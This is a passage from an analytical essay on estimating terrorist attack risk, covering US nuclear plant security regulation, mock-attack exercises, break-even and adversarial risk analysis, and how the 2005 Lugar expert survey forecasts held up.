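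The NRC could safely leave a threat to other agencies only if they could deal with it, so it still had to show that the public was adequately protected. It argued that other federal agencies would stop most aircraft attacks and that measures at the plants would limit the damage from the rest. It cited its own engineering studies as confirming that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and cause a dangerous release. The agency was thus willing to describe vulnerability in terms of probability. The majority found its claim "not implausible". Judge Thomas, who had written the 2006 Diablo Canyon opinion, dissented on this point because studies in the public record, some commissioned by the NRC itself, found that some plants might not withstand the impact.

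The same ambiguity affects how strong a ground attack plants must be able to repel. In 2003 the NRC described the design basis threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face. On that wording, the rule excludes any attacker too strong for a private guard force, however likely the attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics wanted the threat based on the strongest attacker that intelligence agencies considered credible. According to news accounts, a staff proposal to give the attacker in the classified design basis threat more capabilities failed on a 2–2 vote in January 2009. The public cannot tell whether the two commissioners who opposed it thought such attackers unlikely or thought that stopping them was the government's job.

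### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach a target set, the group of safety components that the guards have to protect. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that 57 of 68 plants had been through an exercise by 1998 and that the attackers won at 27 of them, although the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. In 2005, Congress required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at about 5 to 10% a year. The Congressional Research Service counted 23 force-on-force inspections in 2012, and in one exercise the attackers simulated damaging or destroying a complete target set.

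These exercises are the closest equivalent in nuclear security to the pump tests used in an accident assessment. They measure vulnerability only to the attacker the NRC has chosen, so a plant that always wins may still be unable to stop a stronger one. They also provide better evidence about the industry than about any single plant, because each plant is tested so rarely. A plant whose guards would lose 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three exercises in a row over about nine years.

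On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading force-on-force exercises by 2028. NRC staff had recommended only giving plant owners a larger role in planning them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After 2028 the owner will run one exercise and the NRC will observe. Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

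Lyman objects that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option, and doubts that it is consistent with the 2005 law. The industry had proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises, called it a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford."

The NRC answers in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that it keeps the authority to review and approve the scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still pick the target, and that owners would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own plants. The point about realism is fair, since a real attacker might have inside help, but it does not address the conflict of interest that owners have because they must pay for improvements if they fail.

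The NRC commissioners also dropped the labels "effective", "ineffective" and "indeterminate" for the results. Groom expects both sides to learn more once they stop thinking about who won. But the share of plants that fail is one of the few measured numbers in the subject, and it will be harder to compile without these labels.

### Assuming the attack and limiting the harm

A regulator can also assume that an attack happens and require that the harm stay below a limit. This limits conditional risk and seems to require no estimate of how often attacks occur.

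For new reactors, the NRC has moved towards deciding about security without an attack probability. Part 53, its licensing framework for advanced designs, became final in March 2026 and includes "graded security requirements", as ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports. The NRC's 2024 draft based the grading on consequences. An owner would not have had to defend against the design basis threat if analysis showed that the resulting radiation doses outside the plant would stay below a set level.

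In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a security rule that would give other reactors a similar option. Existing plants must now prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal they could instead aim to prevent any release that exceeds a reference dose. An owner who chose this would look for "achievable" target sets. These are sets that the design basis attacker could disable, that the plant could not make good in time, and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above the limit. The requirements would then depend on what the owner found:

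- If no achievable sets exist, even with no credit for guards, alarms or operators, the owner is exempt from most of the main physical protection rule. Some other duties remain, such as cybersecurity and vetting of staff.
- If no achievable sets exist only because guards, alarms or operators would step in, the owner must keep a protection programme but can limit it to making those measures work.
- If achievable sets exist, the owner must meet the whole rule.

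What counts as "achievable" depends on how strong the design basis attacker is assumed to be, which was partly a judgment of what is credible. A plant can be exempt because that attacker could not cause a large release, even though a stronger one could. The method avoids this judgment only when a large release is physically impossible, for example when a reactor contains too little radioactive material to exceed the dose whatever anyone does to it.

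The dose limit also assumes something about frequency. For most reactors it is 25 rem to a person at the edge of the site over any two hours. The NRC's older siting rules used the 25 rem figure to judge sites against accidents "of exceedingly low probability of occurrence". A community might well tolerate that dose once in a million years but not once in fifty. Applying the same figure to sabotage assumes either that successful sabotage is comparably rare or that frequency does not matter.

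In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), published the day the NRC announced the new dose objective, the UCS argued that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that caused severe damage and a release larger than the one at Three Mile Island. The NRC says existing plants would meet the objective by continuing to prevent core damage. Both statements can be true, because the NRC is describing plants that make none of the changes the rule would allow.

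A dose limit measures harm to the public more directly, but the older objective of preventing core damage has a safety margin that the dose limit lacks. Guards who prevent core damage protect the public even if analysts overestimated how well the containment would hold, and a saboteur may try to make it fail.

### Attack difficulty

In *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis for Security Assessment Problems* (2010), Gregory Wyss and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed measuring security by how hard it would be for an adversary to succeed at the most advantageous attack. The usual measure of physical security is the chance that the defenders defeat a given attacker. They objected that this chance tends to stay high as the assumed attacker gets stronger and then drop sharply, so the score may not reflect a real improvement.

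Suppose a site has two weak points, and an attack through either would kill 100 people. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 5, one attack rates 2 and the other 4. A planner should spend money on making the easier attack harder until the two are equally difficult, and any money spent on the other before then is wasted. The planner needs no attack probability to do this, only the assumption that attackers prefer the easier of two equally damaging attacks. The 
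method also allows for attackers who adapt, because the planner already expects them to look for the weakest point.

The difficulty of an attack is also easier to assess than an attacker's intentions, which are hidden and can change in a week. Engineers and guards can study their own site and judge what an attack on it would require, and the answer changes slowly.

The method is harder to apply when attacks differ in both difficulty and harm. Suppose the site has a third weak point with a difficulty of 4, where an attack would kill 1,000 people, and the planner has the money to fix only this one or the one with a difficulty of 2, where an attack would kill 100. If every attempt succeeds, the harder attack is the greater danger only if people attempt it more than a tenth as often as the easier one. The planner's choice therefore depends on a judgment about that ratio. This is still an improvement,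 since Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought experts could judge ratios better than absolute probabilities.

Planners also can't use difficulty alone to decide when a site is secure enough, since they could keep making it harder to attack indefinitely. Whether a difficulty of 4 is enough depends on how many groups could carry out an attack that hard and would want to. The NRC's "Ease" indicator, which the Diablo Canyon group complained about, had the same limitation.

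### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works back to the probability. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and halves the success rate of an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. Each attack that would otherwise have succeeded now costs $5 billion less on average. The measure pays for itself if such attacks come more often than

100 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.02 per year,

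or once in 50 years. An official does not have to say how likely the attack is, only whether it is likelier than that. If the official's experts put the probability anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, the measure is worth buying, and if they put it between 0.001 and 0.01, it is not. Only when their range includes 0.02 does the disagreement among them matter. The NRC backfit example, which broke even at one release from sabotage in 50,000 years, was a calculation of this kind.

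The answer depends on what counts as an attack. The figure of 0.02 refers to attacks that would succeed without the measure. If most attempts would fail anyway, halving the success rate prevents less harm per attempt, so attempts must be more frequent to justify the cost.

| Damage from a successful attack | Chance of success before and after | Saved per attempt | Break-even frequency of attempts |
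|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% → 50% | $5 billion | once in 50 years |
| $10 billion | 40% → 20% | $2 billion | once in 20 years |
| $10 billion | 10% → 5% | $0.5 billion | once in 5 years |
| $100 billion | 10% → 5% | $5 billion | once in 50 years |

The break-even frequency also depends on how attackers react. Suppose that 40% of the attackers in the first row respond to the new measure by choosing an undefended target of equal value, where they are sure to succeed. The expected loss per attack is then 0.6 × $5 billion + 0.4 × $10 billion = $7 billion. The measure saves only $3 billion per attack and breaks even at one attack in 30 years. If all the attackers switch targets, the measure saves nothing and is not justified at any attack frequency. Break-even analysis therefore removes the need for an exact attack probability but still requires a judgment about how attackers will respond.

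Break-even analysis could also make it easier to argue about the size of the design basis threat. Suppose that preparing every plant for a stronger attacker would cost $200 million a year. Without the upgrade, this attacker would certainly succeed and cause $50 billion of damage. With it, the attacker would fail half the time. The upgrade would break even at one such attack every 125 years. Commissioners who vote against it are acting as if such attacks are rarer than that, unless they think the defence is someone else's responsibility. Officials can see this break-even frequency and accept or reject it, whereas the other methods leave the probability hidden.

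### From a common risk framework to "credible risks"

In 2012 an NRC task force led by Commissioner George Apostolakis published *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150), which recommended a common risk management approach for everything the agency regulates, covering security as well as safety. NRC staff studied the proposal for several years and advised against a formal agency-wide framework. In March 2016 the commissioners agreed to keep the existing approach.

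The commissioners did take one step in the same direction in October 2016. They decided that the "high assurance" of protection required by the security rules meant the same thing as the "reasonable assurance" required by the safety rules, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. An agency that accepts some risk from sabotage must have at least a rough idea of how much it is accepting, but the commissioners did not give a figure.

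The rule proposed in June 2026 would write "reasonable assurance" into the security regulations. It comes from the same May 2025 presidential order that told the NRC to revise its environmental reviews. The order also directed the agency to revise its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks," so the NRC must decide which risks are credible.

Apart from the dose objective, the main changes concern guards. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. Owners could rely partly or wholly on local police or other outside forces, but would need the commissioners' prior approval to rely on them wholly. In January 2025 the agency had proposed a milder version in *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025), which would let owners count the police response in their security plans. The changes would also cut guards'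 tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Every plant would still hold at least one mock attack a year.

In announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies and that the new ones would cut unnecessary burden "without compromising security." The case for the proposal is that plants would still have to stop the design basis attacker and that owners know best how to do it. For instance, a fixed lighting standard can be pointless if a plant's cameras work in the dark. Lyman, for the UCS, thinks the aim is just to save owners money. He argues that local police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The UCS did welcome one part of the proposal,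 which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels.

The rule is not yet in force. The NRC extended the comment period in July (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). In late October it described a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactors, as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). NRC staff had earlier planned to publish the final security rule on 23 November 2026, but a May timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a nuclear energy policy group, gave the date as 11 January 2027.

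The NRC estimates that the proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, or about $45 million to $52 million a year. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The published summary of costs and benefits lists these savings and, as a qualitative benefit, gains in regulatory efficiency. It has no entry for a change in the risk of sabotage, which amounts to assuming that the risk would stay the same.

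Break-even analysis shows how much depends on that assumption. If a successful attack on a reactor would cost $100 billion, an illustrative figure, saving $50 million a year is worthwhile only if the rule raises the annual chance of such an attack, across all the country's plants together, by less than one in 2,000. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the threshold is one in 200. Some of the savings come from changes that have little to do with guards, such as less frequent drug testing, so a smaller increase would cancel out the savings from the guard changes alone. The NRC's confidence that security will stay adequate implies that the real increase is below the break-even level, and the UCS's objections suggest that it is above it, but neither has offered an estimate.

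## Does an attack probability mean anything when attackers react?

An estimate of how much a weaker guard force raises the risk of sabotage has to account for attackers who notice the change. Critics of attack probabilities think the method fails here because the estimate describes attackers as they were before the defender acted. Supporters answer that analysts can always revise the estimate.

### Multiplying the three terms

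In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), Tony Cox, a risk analyst who had sat on the Academies committee, examined the formula as DHS applied it to critical infrastructure. He objected that it ignores correlations among its terms, that the resulting risks cannot be added together, that the scores cannot show where to spend money, and that the terms are ambiguous.

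A made-up case shows how much a correlation between threat and vulnerability can matter. On half of all days a site is poorly defended and an attack would succeed 90% of the time. On the other days it would succeed 10% of the time. The average vulnerability is 0.5, so with a threat of 0.1 attacks a year and 100 deaths per success, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives 5 expected deaths a year. If the attacker watches the site and strikes only on poorly defended days, the correct figure is 9. A second site with the same threat and consequence but a steady vulnerability of 0.6 scores 6. The formula therefore ranks the second site as the greater risk, although the first has more expected deaths.

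RAND defines vulnerability as conditional on an attack occurring, so the right figure for the first site was 0.9. But an engineer asked how vulnerable the site is might reasonably answer 0.5, which is the ambiguity Cox points out.

Adding up the risk scores of individual sites can misstate the total risk when the sites depend on one another. If either of two power lines can supply a town alone, an attack on one does no harm, so each line scores zero, yet losing both blacks out the town. The scores are also a poor guide to spending because they measure the size of a risk, not how much spending would reduce it. A million dollars might cut expected deaths from 100 to 99 at one site and from 20 to 10 at another.

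Flood analysts face these problems too, but Cox's remaining objection applies only to attackers. Analysts who assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions, without modelling how the opponent pursues its goals, can get ambiguous or mistaken answers. He preferred two-level optimisation, which resembles the committee's model of visible defences but leaves out the defender's response after the attack.

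### Two targets and one guard

Suppose there is a 0.10 probability each year that someone attempts an attack. Of these attempts, 80% are against target A, where a success costs 1,000, and 20% are against target B, where it costs 800. Half of all attempts succeed. The expected loss per year is

0.10 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 800) = 48.

A guard at A would cut the success rate there to 0.1. If the attackers' choices stay the same, the annual loss falls by 32, to 16. If everyone who would have attacked A attacks B instead, it falls by only 8, to 0.10 × 0.5 × 800 = 40.

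An analyst who follows Ezell and von Winterfeldt's advice will re-estimate the probabilities with the guard in place. If the analyst expects all the attackers to move, the shares become 0% and 100%, and the same formula gives 40. PRA allows this re-estimation. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states that the probability of the event has to be conditional on the defender's actions.

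The dispute is therefore about when and how to reassess. If analysts wait until the attackers have moved, they will get the right answer too late to help the official decide on the guard. To reassess earlier, they have to predict how many attackers will move. If a share *m* of A's attackers goes to B, the loss is 16 + 24*m*. A guard costing 20 a year is worth having only if fewer than half of them would move.

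Fixed probabilities cause larger errors in some decisions than in others. In the last column below, attackers avoid a target if it is the only one guarded, and return to their usual 80/20 split if both are guarded.

| Guards | Expected loss if choices stay the same | Expected loss if attackers avoid the guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| A only | 16 | 40 |
| B only | 41.6 | 50 |
| Both | 9.6 | 9.6 |

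Guarding both targets saves 38.4 on either assumption. Using fixed probabilities divides that saving wrongly, attributing 32 to the guard at A and 6.4 to the guard added afterwards at B, when the true figures are 8 and 30.4. An official working from the fixed figures would probably guard only A. Guarding only B is worse than doing nothing, because it drives attackers to the more valuable target. Brown and Cox had this in mind when they warned that PRA can recommend measures that increase risk.

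### What the attacker can find out

Reassessing in advance requires the analyst to predict what the attacker will do, and the attacker may know more than the analyst. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker wants only to succeed, and both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can cut that toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

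An analyst who uses the shared figures expects the attacker to choose B and prepares for B. But suppose the attacker can first do research that shows whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Preparing only for B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the effort between A and B would save 576,000.

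Brown and Cox present this as a failure of PRA. But the analysis that fails assumes that the attacker takes whichever option looks best on the defender's figures, which is closer to the committee's decision tree than to the DHS method. If intelligence analysts had given A any probability between 20% and about 94% and multiplied by the original success rates, they would have recommended splitting the effort.

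The defender may not know what research the attacker can do. Without any, the probability that he chooses A is 0. If he can research B it is 0.4, and if he can research both (and prefers A when both would work) it is 0.3. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possibilities an uncertainty set, and recommend the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad. Their figures imply these expected deaths, in thousands:

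| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for A | 600 | 612 | 450 |
| Prepare for B | 60 | 180 | 342 |
| Split the effort | 120 | 144 | 144 |

Splitting has the best worst case, and the defender can see this without judging how likely each column is. But an official who thought the first two columns equally likely, and the third impossible, would expect 120,000 deaths after preparing for B and 132,000 after splitting. The research also matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. If it could at most move B's chance to 40% or 80% and A's to 25% or 35%, he attacks B whatever he learns, and preparing for B is right.

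Brown and Cox's numbers do not support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks. They reason that he then sometimes gives up. He does so 28% of the time, but every attack he makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%. Without research, he always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Giving the attacker better information therefore lowers the threat, meaning the chance of an attempt, but raises the expected harm.

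Past data can also mislead the defender. In another of their invented examples, the attackers know which of their members are elite and which are ordinary, but the defender sees only the totals.

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

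B is about twice as likely to succeed as A for both groups, but the totals make A look four times as likely to succeed. The defender, relying on the totals, strengthens A and expects any attackers who switch to B to do badly. If all of A's attackers switched and kept their group's success rate, the overall rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. Oddly, elite attackers in this example nearly always choose the attack that fails more often. They must have some reason, perhaps that A does more damage, and in that case the defender cannot decide from success rates alone which attack to spend money on stopping.

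### Estimates that attackers read

If a defender publishes a ranking of five attacks by probability, an attacker who studies it can avoid the top two, and also the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. He then always chooses the third, so any ranking the defender could publish is wrong.

Brown and Cox also describe the opposite case. An attacker who has no idea what will work may use the defender's assessment as a guide and attempt whatever it ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then predict the attack correctly, so one produced by a random number generator would be as accurate as one from a panel of experts.

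Both cases are a problem for treating an attack probability as a fact about the world, like the rate at which pipes break, but neither prevents a private estimate. An analyst who knows the attacker's rule can predict the middle attack with certainty, as long as the attacker never sees the prediction. In the self-fulfilling case, the defender could even steer the attack to the best-defended target by publishing a ranking that puts it first. But the rule is hard to know, because two attackers can respond to the same published ranking in opposite ways.

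Secrecy helps only partly. DHS classified its bioterrorism assessment, but guards, barriers and large purchases of vaccine are hard to hide, and an attacker can infer from them what the defender fears.

### The published reply

Ezell and Collins (2011) answered Brown and Cox in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox (2011) quoted its main points and replied to them in the same issue, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that Ezell's own paper had already listed. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts assessing attack probabilities consider what terrorists know. They also objected that "simple toy examples" do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems.

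The complaint about repackaging amounts to a concession that the limitations are real. The remark about intelligence analysts is a more useful concession, because it implies that an attack probability has to reflect what the attacker knows. An engineer estimating a pump's failure rate has no adversary's knowledge to account for, so the remark is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of "no fundamental difference" between the two kinds of conditioning.

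Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is true but proves less than they wanted. In the research example, the probability of attack B given what the attacker has learned is either 1 or 0, and the defender cannot know which. The defender can still average over what the attacker might learn:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

That 0.6 is a proper probability, and Brown and Cox used it themselves to show that splitting the effort saves more lives. They wrote in their original paper that analysts can and should model the attacker's future information. They object to analysts who skip this step and ask experts for a number. But the averaging becomes guesswork when the defender has no idea what the attacker could find out.

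Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about toy examples, because a single counterexample disproves the general claim that the product formula is a sound guide to spending. But a counterexample cannot show how often the formula goes wrong in practice or by how much. Ezell and Collins were right to ask whether the alternatives would scale. Brown and Cox wrote that "better risk analysis is easy", but Brown's own optimisation model for the committee could not handle all the alternating decisions in the DHS tree.

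### Putting a probability on the attacker's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines game theory with statistical risk analysis to estimate an opponent's response before it happens. Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both share a starting distribution over them. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic when both sides are hiding what they know. They advise only the defender and treat the attacker's choice as uncertain.

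The defender needs p(*a* | *d*), the probability of attack *a* if she adopts defence *d*. She models the attacker's decision from his point of view, including how much he values each outcome and how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed. She does not know these quantities, so she gives each a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from every distribution, finds the attacker's best attack against defence *d* given those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack *a* is best is p(*a* | *d*).

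Applied to the two targets, suppose an attacker values success at A as 1 and success at B as *w*, and the defender thinks *w* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.25. With no guards, the attacker chooses A whenever *w* is below 1, which is 80% of the time, as before. With a guard at A, he compares 0.1 × 1 with 0.5 × *w* and chooses A only if *w* is below 0.2, which is 16% of the time. The expected loss is

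0.10 × (0.16 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.5 × 800) = 35.2.

The defender got this figure without installing the guard or consulting the experts again. She can also allow for attackers who would not notice the guard. If they make up 30% of attackers, the loss is 0.7 × 35.2 + 0.3 × 16, or about 29.4.

The answer depends heavily on the distribution she chose for *w*, and she cannot use the 80/20 split to check that choice. Suppose instead that 80% of attackers value B at 0.9 and the rest value it at 1.1. The split without guards is still 80/20, but once A has a guard everyone goes to B and the loss is 40. If the 80% value B at only 0.1, perhaps because A is the symbol they hate, they all stay at A and the loss is 16. Present choices show how many attackers prefer A but not how strongly, and the strength of the preference determines how many will move.

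Rios and Rios Insua's own example, also with invented inputs, concerns whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The defender thinks 80% of potential hijackers can reason through her decision and the rest have only a rough idea of what she will do. The simulation puts the chance of an attempted hijacking at 84% for the first group and 39% for the second, or 75% overall. On the defender's scale, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. With the same inputs, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt exceeds 31%, so the 75% estimate could be far off without changing the advice.

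The method can also exploit attackers' false beliefs. In another example, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites and thinks the attacker overestimates the share at Site 1. Her best plan is to openly move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker still thinks Site 2 is weaker and attacks it with probability 0.94, and the chance that the attack fails rises from 50% to about 63%. Moving much more than 15% would reveal that Site 1 had become the weaker site. If both sides knew the true allocation, the best plan would be to leave it equal.

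When a defender models an attacker who is also modelling the defender, the reasoning can go on forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no further information, use a deliberately vague probability distribution there, and check whether the recommendation changes when they vary it. The analyst also has to form beliefs about what kind of strategic calculation the opponent uses, as Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial risk analysis*, and real opponents may not calculate much.

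The game theorist John Harsanyi objected to an earlier version of this approach, by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, because probabilities over an opponent's actions are hard to assess. Adversarial risk analysis reduces the difficulty by asking experts about the opponent's aims and beliefs, which they may know something about, but they can still be wrong. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) acknowledges that the recommended defence is based on the attacker the defender has predicted, not the real one. Rios and Rios Insua also expect the exact calculations to become intractable for real problems, which may involve hundreds of possible decisions.

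### Hedging against an attacker who moves

A defender who cannot predict how many attackers will switch targets can choose a defence that gives them no reason to switch. The guard at A cut the success rate there by 0.4. Suppose the defender can divide that reduction freely between A and B. If she cuts the success rate by about 0.23 at A and 0.17 at B, an attempt on either causes an average loss of 267. The expected loss is then 26.7 a year, whichever target attackers prefer.

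Concentrating everything on A gives a loss between 16 and 40. It is the better plan only if fewer than 44% of A's attackers would move, so the defender does not need to know the exact share. In the simulation, 80% of them moved, so spreading was the better plan.

Golany and colleagues proved that, when a defence's effect grows in proportion to spending, concentrating the money is best against chance events and spreading it is best against an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money among sites proportionally. A government that pays for flood defences and counterterrorism from one budget therefore cannot use the same allocation rule for both. Zhuang and Bier (2007) made a related criticism of "all-hazards" planning, which looks for protections that work in every kind of emergency but does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

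Defenders who spread the money don't need to know which target attackers prefer, but they still need to know how often attackers attack. If the yearly probability of an attempt were 0.01 instead of 0.10, spreading would save 2.1 a year, not 21.3, and the money might do more good if spent on a levee.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

If an analyst estimates an attack probability once and uses it for every proposed defence, the estimate fails when attackers move elsewhere, wait for a weak day or do their own research. The analyst can account for all three by estimating a separate probability for each defence and averaging over what the attacker may know. An attacker can make every such estimate wrong only if the defender publishes it and the attacker reads it and acts against it.

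Attacks that no defender has thought of are a harder case. Each year without an accident lowers the estimated rate of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" accidents. A year without an attack is weaker evidence, since a group may spend that year learning how to do something new. The defender can still hold a degree of belief about unlisted attacks, but two careful analysts could easily hold very different ones.

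The main remaining question is how many attackers move, and it is empirical. In the two-target case, three attempts after the guard arrives could nearly answer it. If nobody moves, the chance that all three are at B is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and if everyone moves it is 100%. Three attempts would take about 30 years at one per decade, but three weeks at one per week. Evidence about movement therefore has to come mainly from common attacks, recorded before and after a new defence at both the protected target and its neighbours. An analyst who applies it to rare, catastrophic attacks assumes that the people who plan them respond similarly.

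Captured plans and interviews could help analysts estimate how strongly attackers prefer particular targets, which counts of past attacks cannot reveal. The most useful records would show which targets a group considered and rejected, and why. Analysts could also forecast what share of attackers will switch targets before a defence is installed, then score the forecast later. A series of these forecasts would test whether experts can reassess attack probabilities in advance, as the case for conditional attack probabilities assumes.

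## How well have attack estimates held up in practice?

Few attack forecasts are public, so outsiders can rarely score them once their dates have passed. DHS classified the BTRA and reported its results as shares of a total, so outsiders cannot compare them with events. The best public test is a 2005 survey whose forecast deadlines have all passed.

### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely four kinds of attack were within five and ten years. Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had co-written the 1991 law that paid for securing and destroying former Soviet weapons. He sent out 132 questionnaires and got 85 back, from former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors, diplomats and academics. The nuclear question covered an explosion in an attack anywhere in the world, by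 anyone, while the other three covered major terrorist attacks.

| Attack | Five years: average | Five years: median | Ten years: average | Ten years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The experts' answers to every ten-year question ranged from 0 to 100%. The median estimate for a chemical attack is the same over ten years as over five, as if the typical expert saw no added risk in the second five years. This may be a misprint.

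Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-analysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and reported that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. The chemical question is open to interpretation. Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with a chemical weapon in 2013, but Lugar had asked about attacks by terrorists. Insurgents in Iraq carried out several bombings in 2007 that also released a toxic gas, but the survey did not define "major" or "numerous fatalities" precisely enough to settle whether they count.

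### What quiet years can show

An estimated 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years leaves a 71% chance of none, so a decade without an attack does not refute the estimate. Suppose an official in 2005 thought that a ten-year risk of 30% and one of 3% were equally plausible. By 2015, after no attack, the official should have favoured the lower figure, but only by 58% to 42%. If the two candidates had been 1% and 0.1%, the official's confidence in the lower figure would have risen only from 50% to 50.2%.

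People have misread the record in both directions. None of the averages for the five-year estimates was above 28%, so the estimates could be valid even without an attack. In December 2009, however, a contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that they would be valid only if 2010 was a terrible year.

Booker and colleagues made a subtler mistake. They calculated that the experts' five-year averages implied roughly a 50% chance of three quiet periods in a row, and concluded that the averages were no better than flipping a coin. But that 50% is the probability of what actually happened if the estimates were right, so 15 quiet years should not have surprised anyone who believed the experts. They also counted only answers of 0% as correct, although an expert who said 10% was not wrong.

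Combining the four kinds of attack gives a stronger test of the estimates. Lugar put the combined risk at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not tell how he had reached these figures. Treating the four averages as independent gives 61% and 80%. Lugar said the risks were not independent, so he may have allowed for some overlap. Four five-year periods have now passed. If the combined risk had been 50% in each, the chance of no attack in any of them would be one in 16.

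The same record would have a 66% chance if the combined risk were 10% per period, and a 96% chance if it were 1%. The record is therefore about ten times as likely under a 10% risk as under a 50% risk, but it hardly helps distinguish 10% from 1%. The experts' figures were probably too high, but nobody can say by how much.

Even that calls for caution, because the experts gave no estimates for the years after 2015. Lugar also published the survey to win support for more work on securing weapons, so if governments acted on the warning, that may be why the forecast failed.

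Booker and colleagues also used Bayes' theorem to update the experts' answers with the historical record. The average estimate for a nuclear attack fell only from 16.4% to 12.8% over five years and from 29.2% to 23.2% over ten. Their update appears to count one period without an attack per question. Counting all four five-year periods since 2005 would lower the five-year figure to about 8%. Booker and colleagues offered their update only as an illustration, because they doubted that the survey was a sound starting point.

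A record without attacks can only show that an estimate was too high. If an expert in 2005 put the risk at one in a million and the true figure was one in 100, the next twenty years would probably still have passed without an attack, and the estimate would have seemed accurate.

### A forecast that failed

Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This is a better test because the answer is a count and did not depend on a single rare event. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no other country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons in the twenty years after the survey.

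| Period | Median forecast | Actual | Experts who expected at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 1 | 69 of 77 |
| 20 years | 6 | 1 | 60 of 63 |

The five-year forecast was much better, with a median of two against an actual figure of one. Over longer periods nearly everyone was too pessimistic. Lugar had described the five- and ten-year answers as "extremely consistent", but most of the experts were wrong about the ten-year figure.

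These forecasts were about governments, which build weapons over years and under observation. Terrorist groups may be harder or easier to predict. Still, the same people judged both, so it would be odd to trust their figures for attacks much more than those for weapons programmes.

### Disagreement among the experts

Lugar never published the individual answers, so Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 of them from his bar charts. The kind of attack and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably came from differences in what the experts knew or how they used numbers. Replacing one respondent with another would usually have changed the estimate more than asking about radiological instead of nuclear attack.

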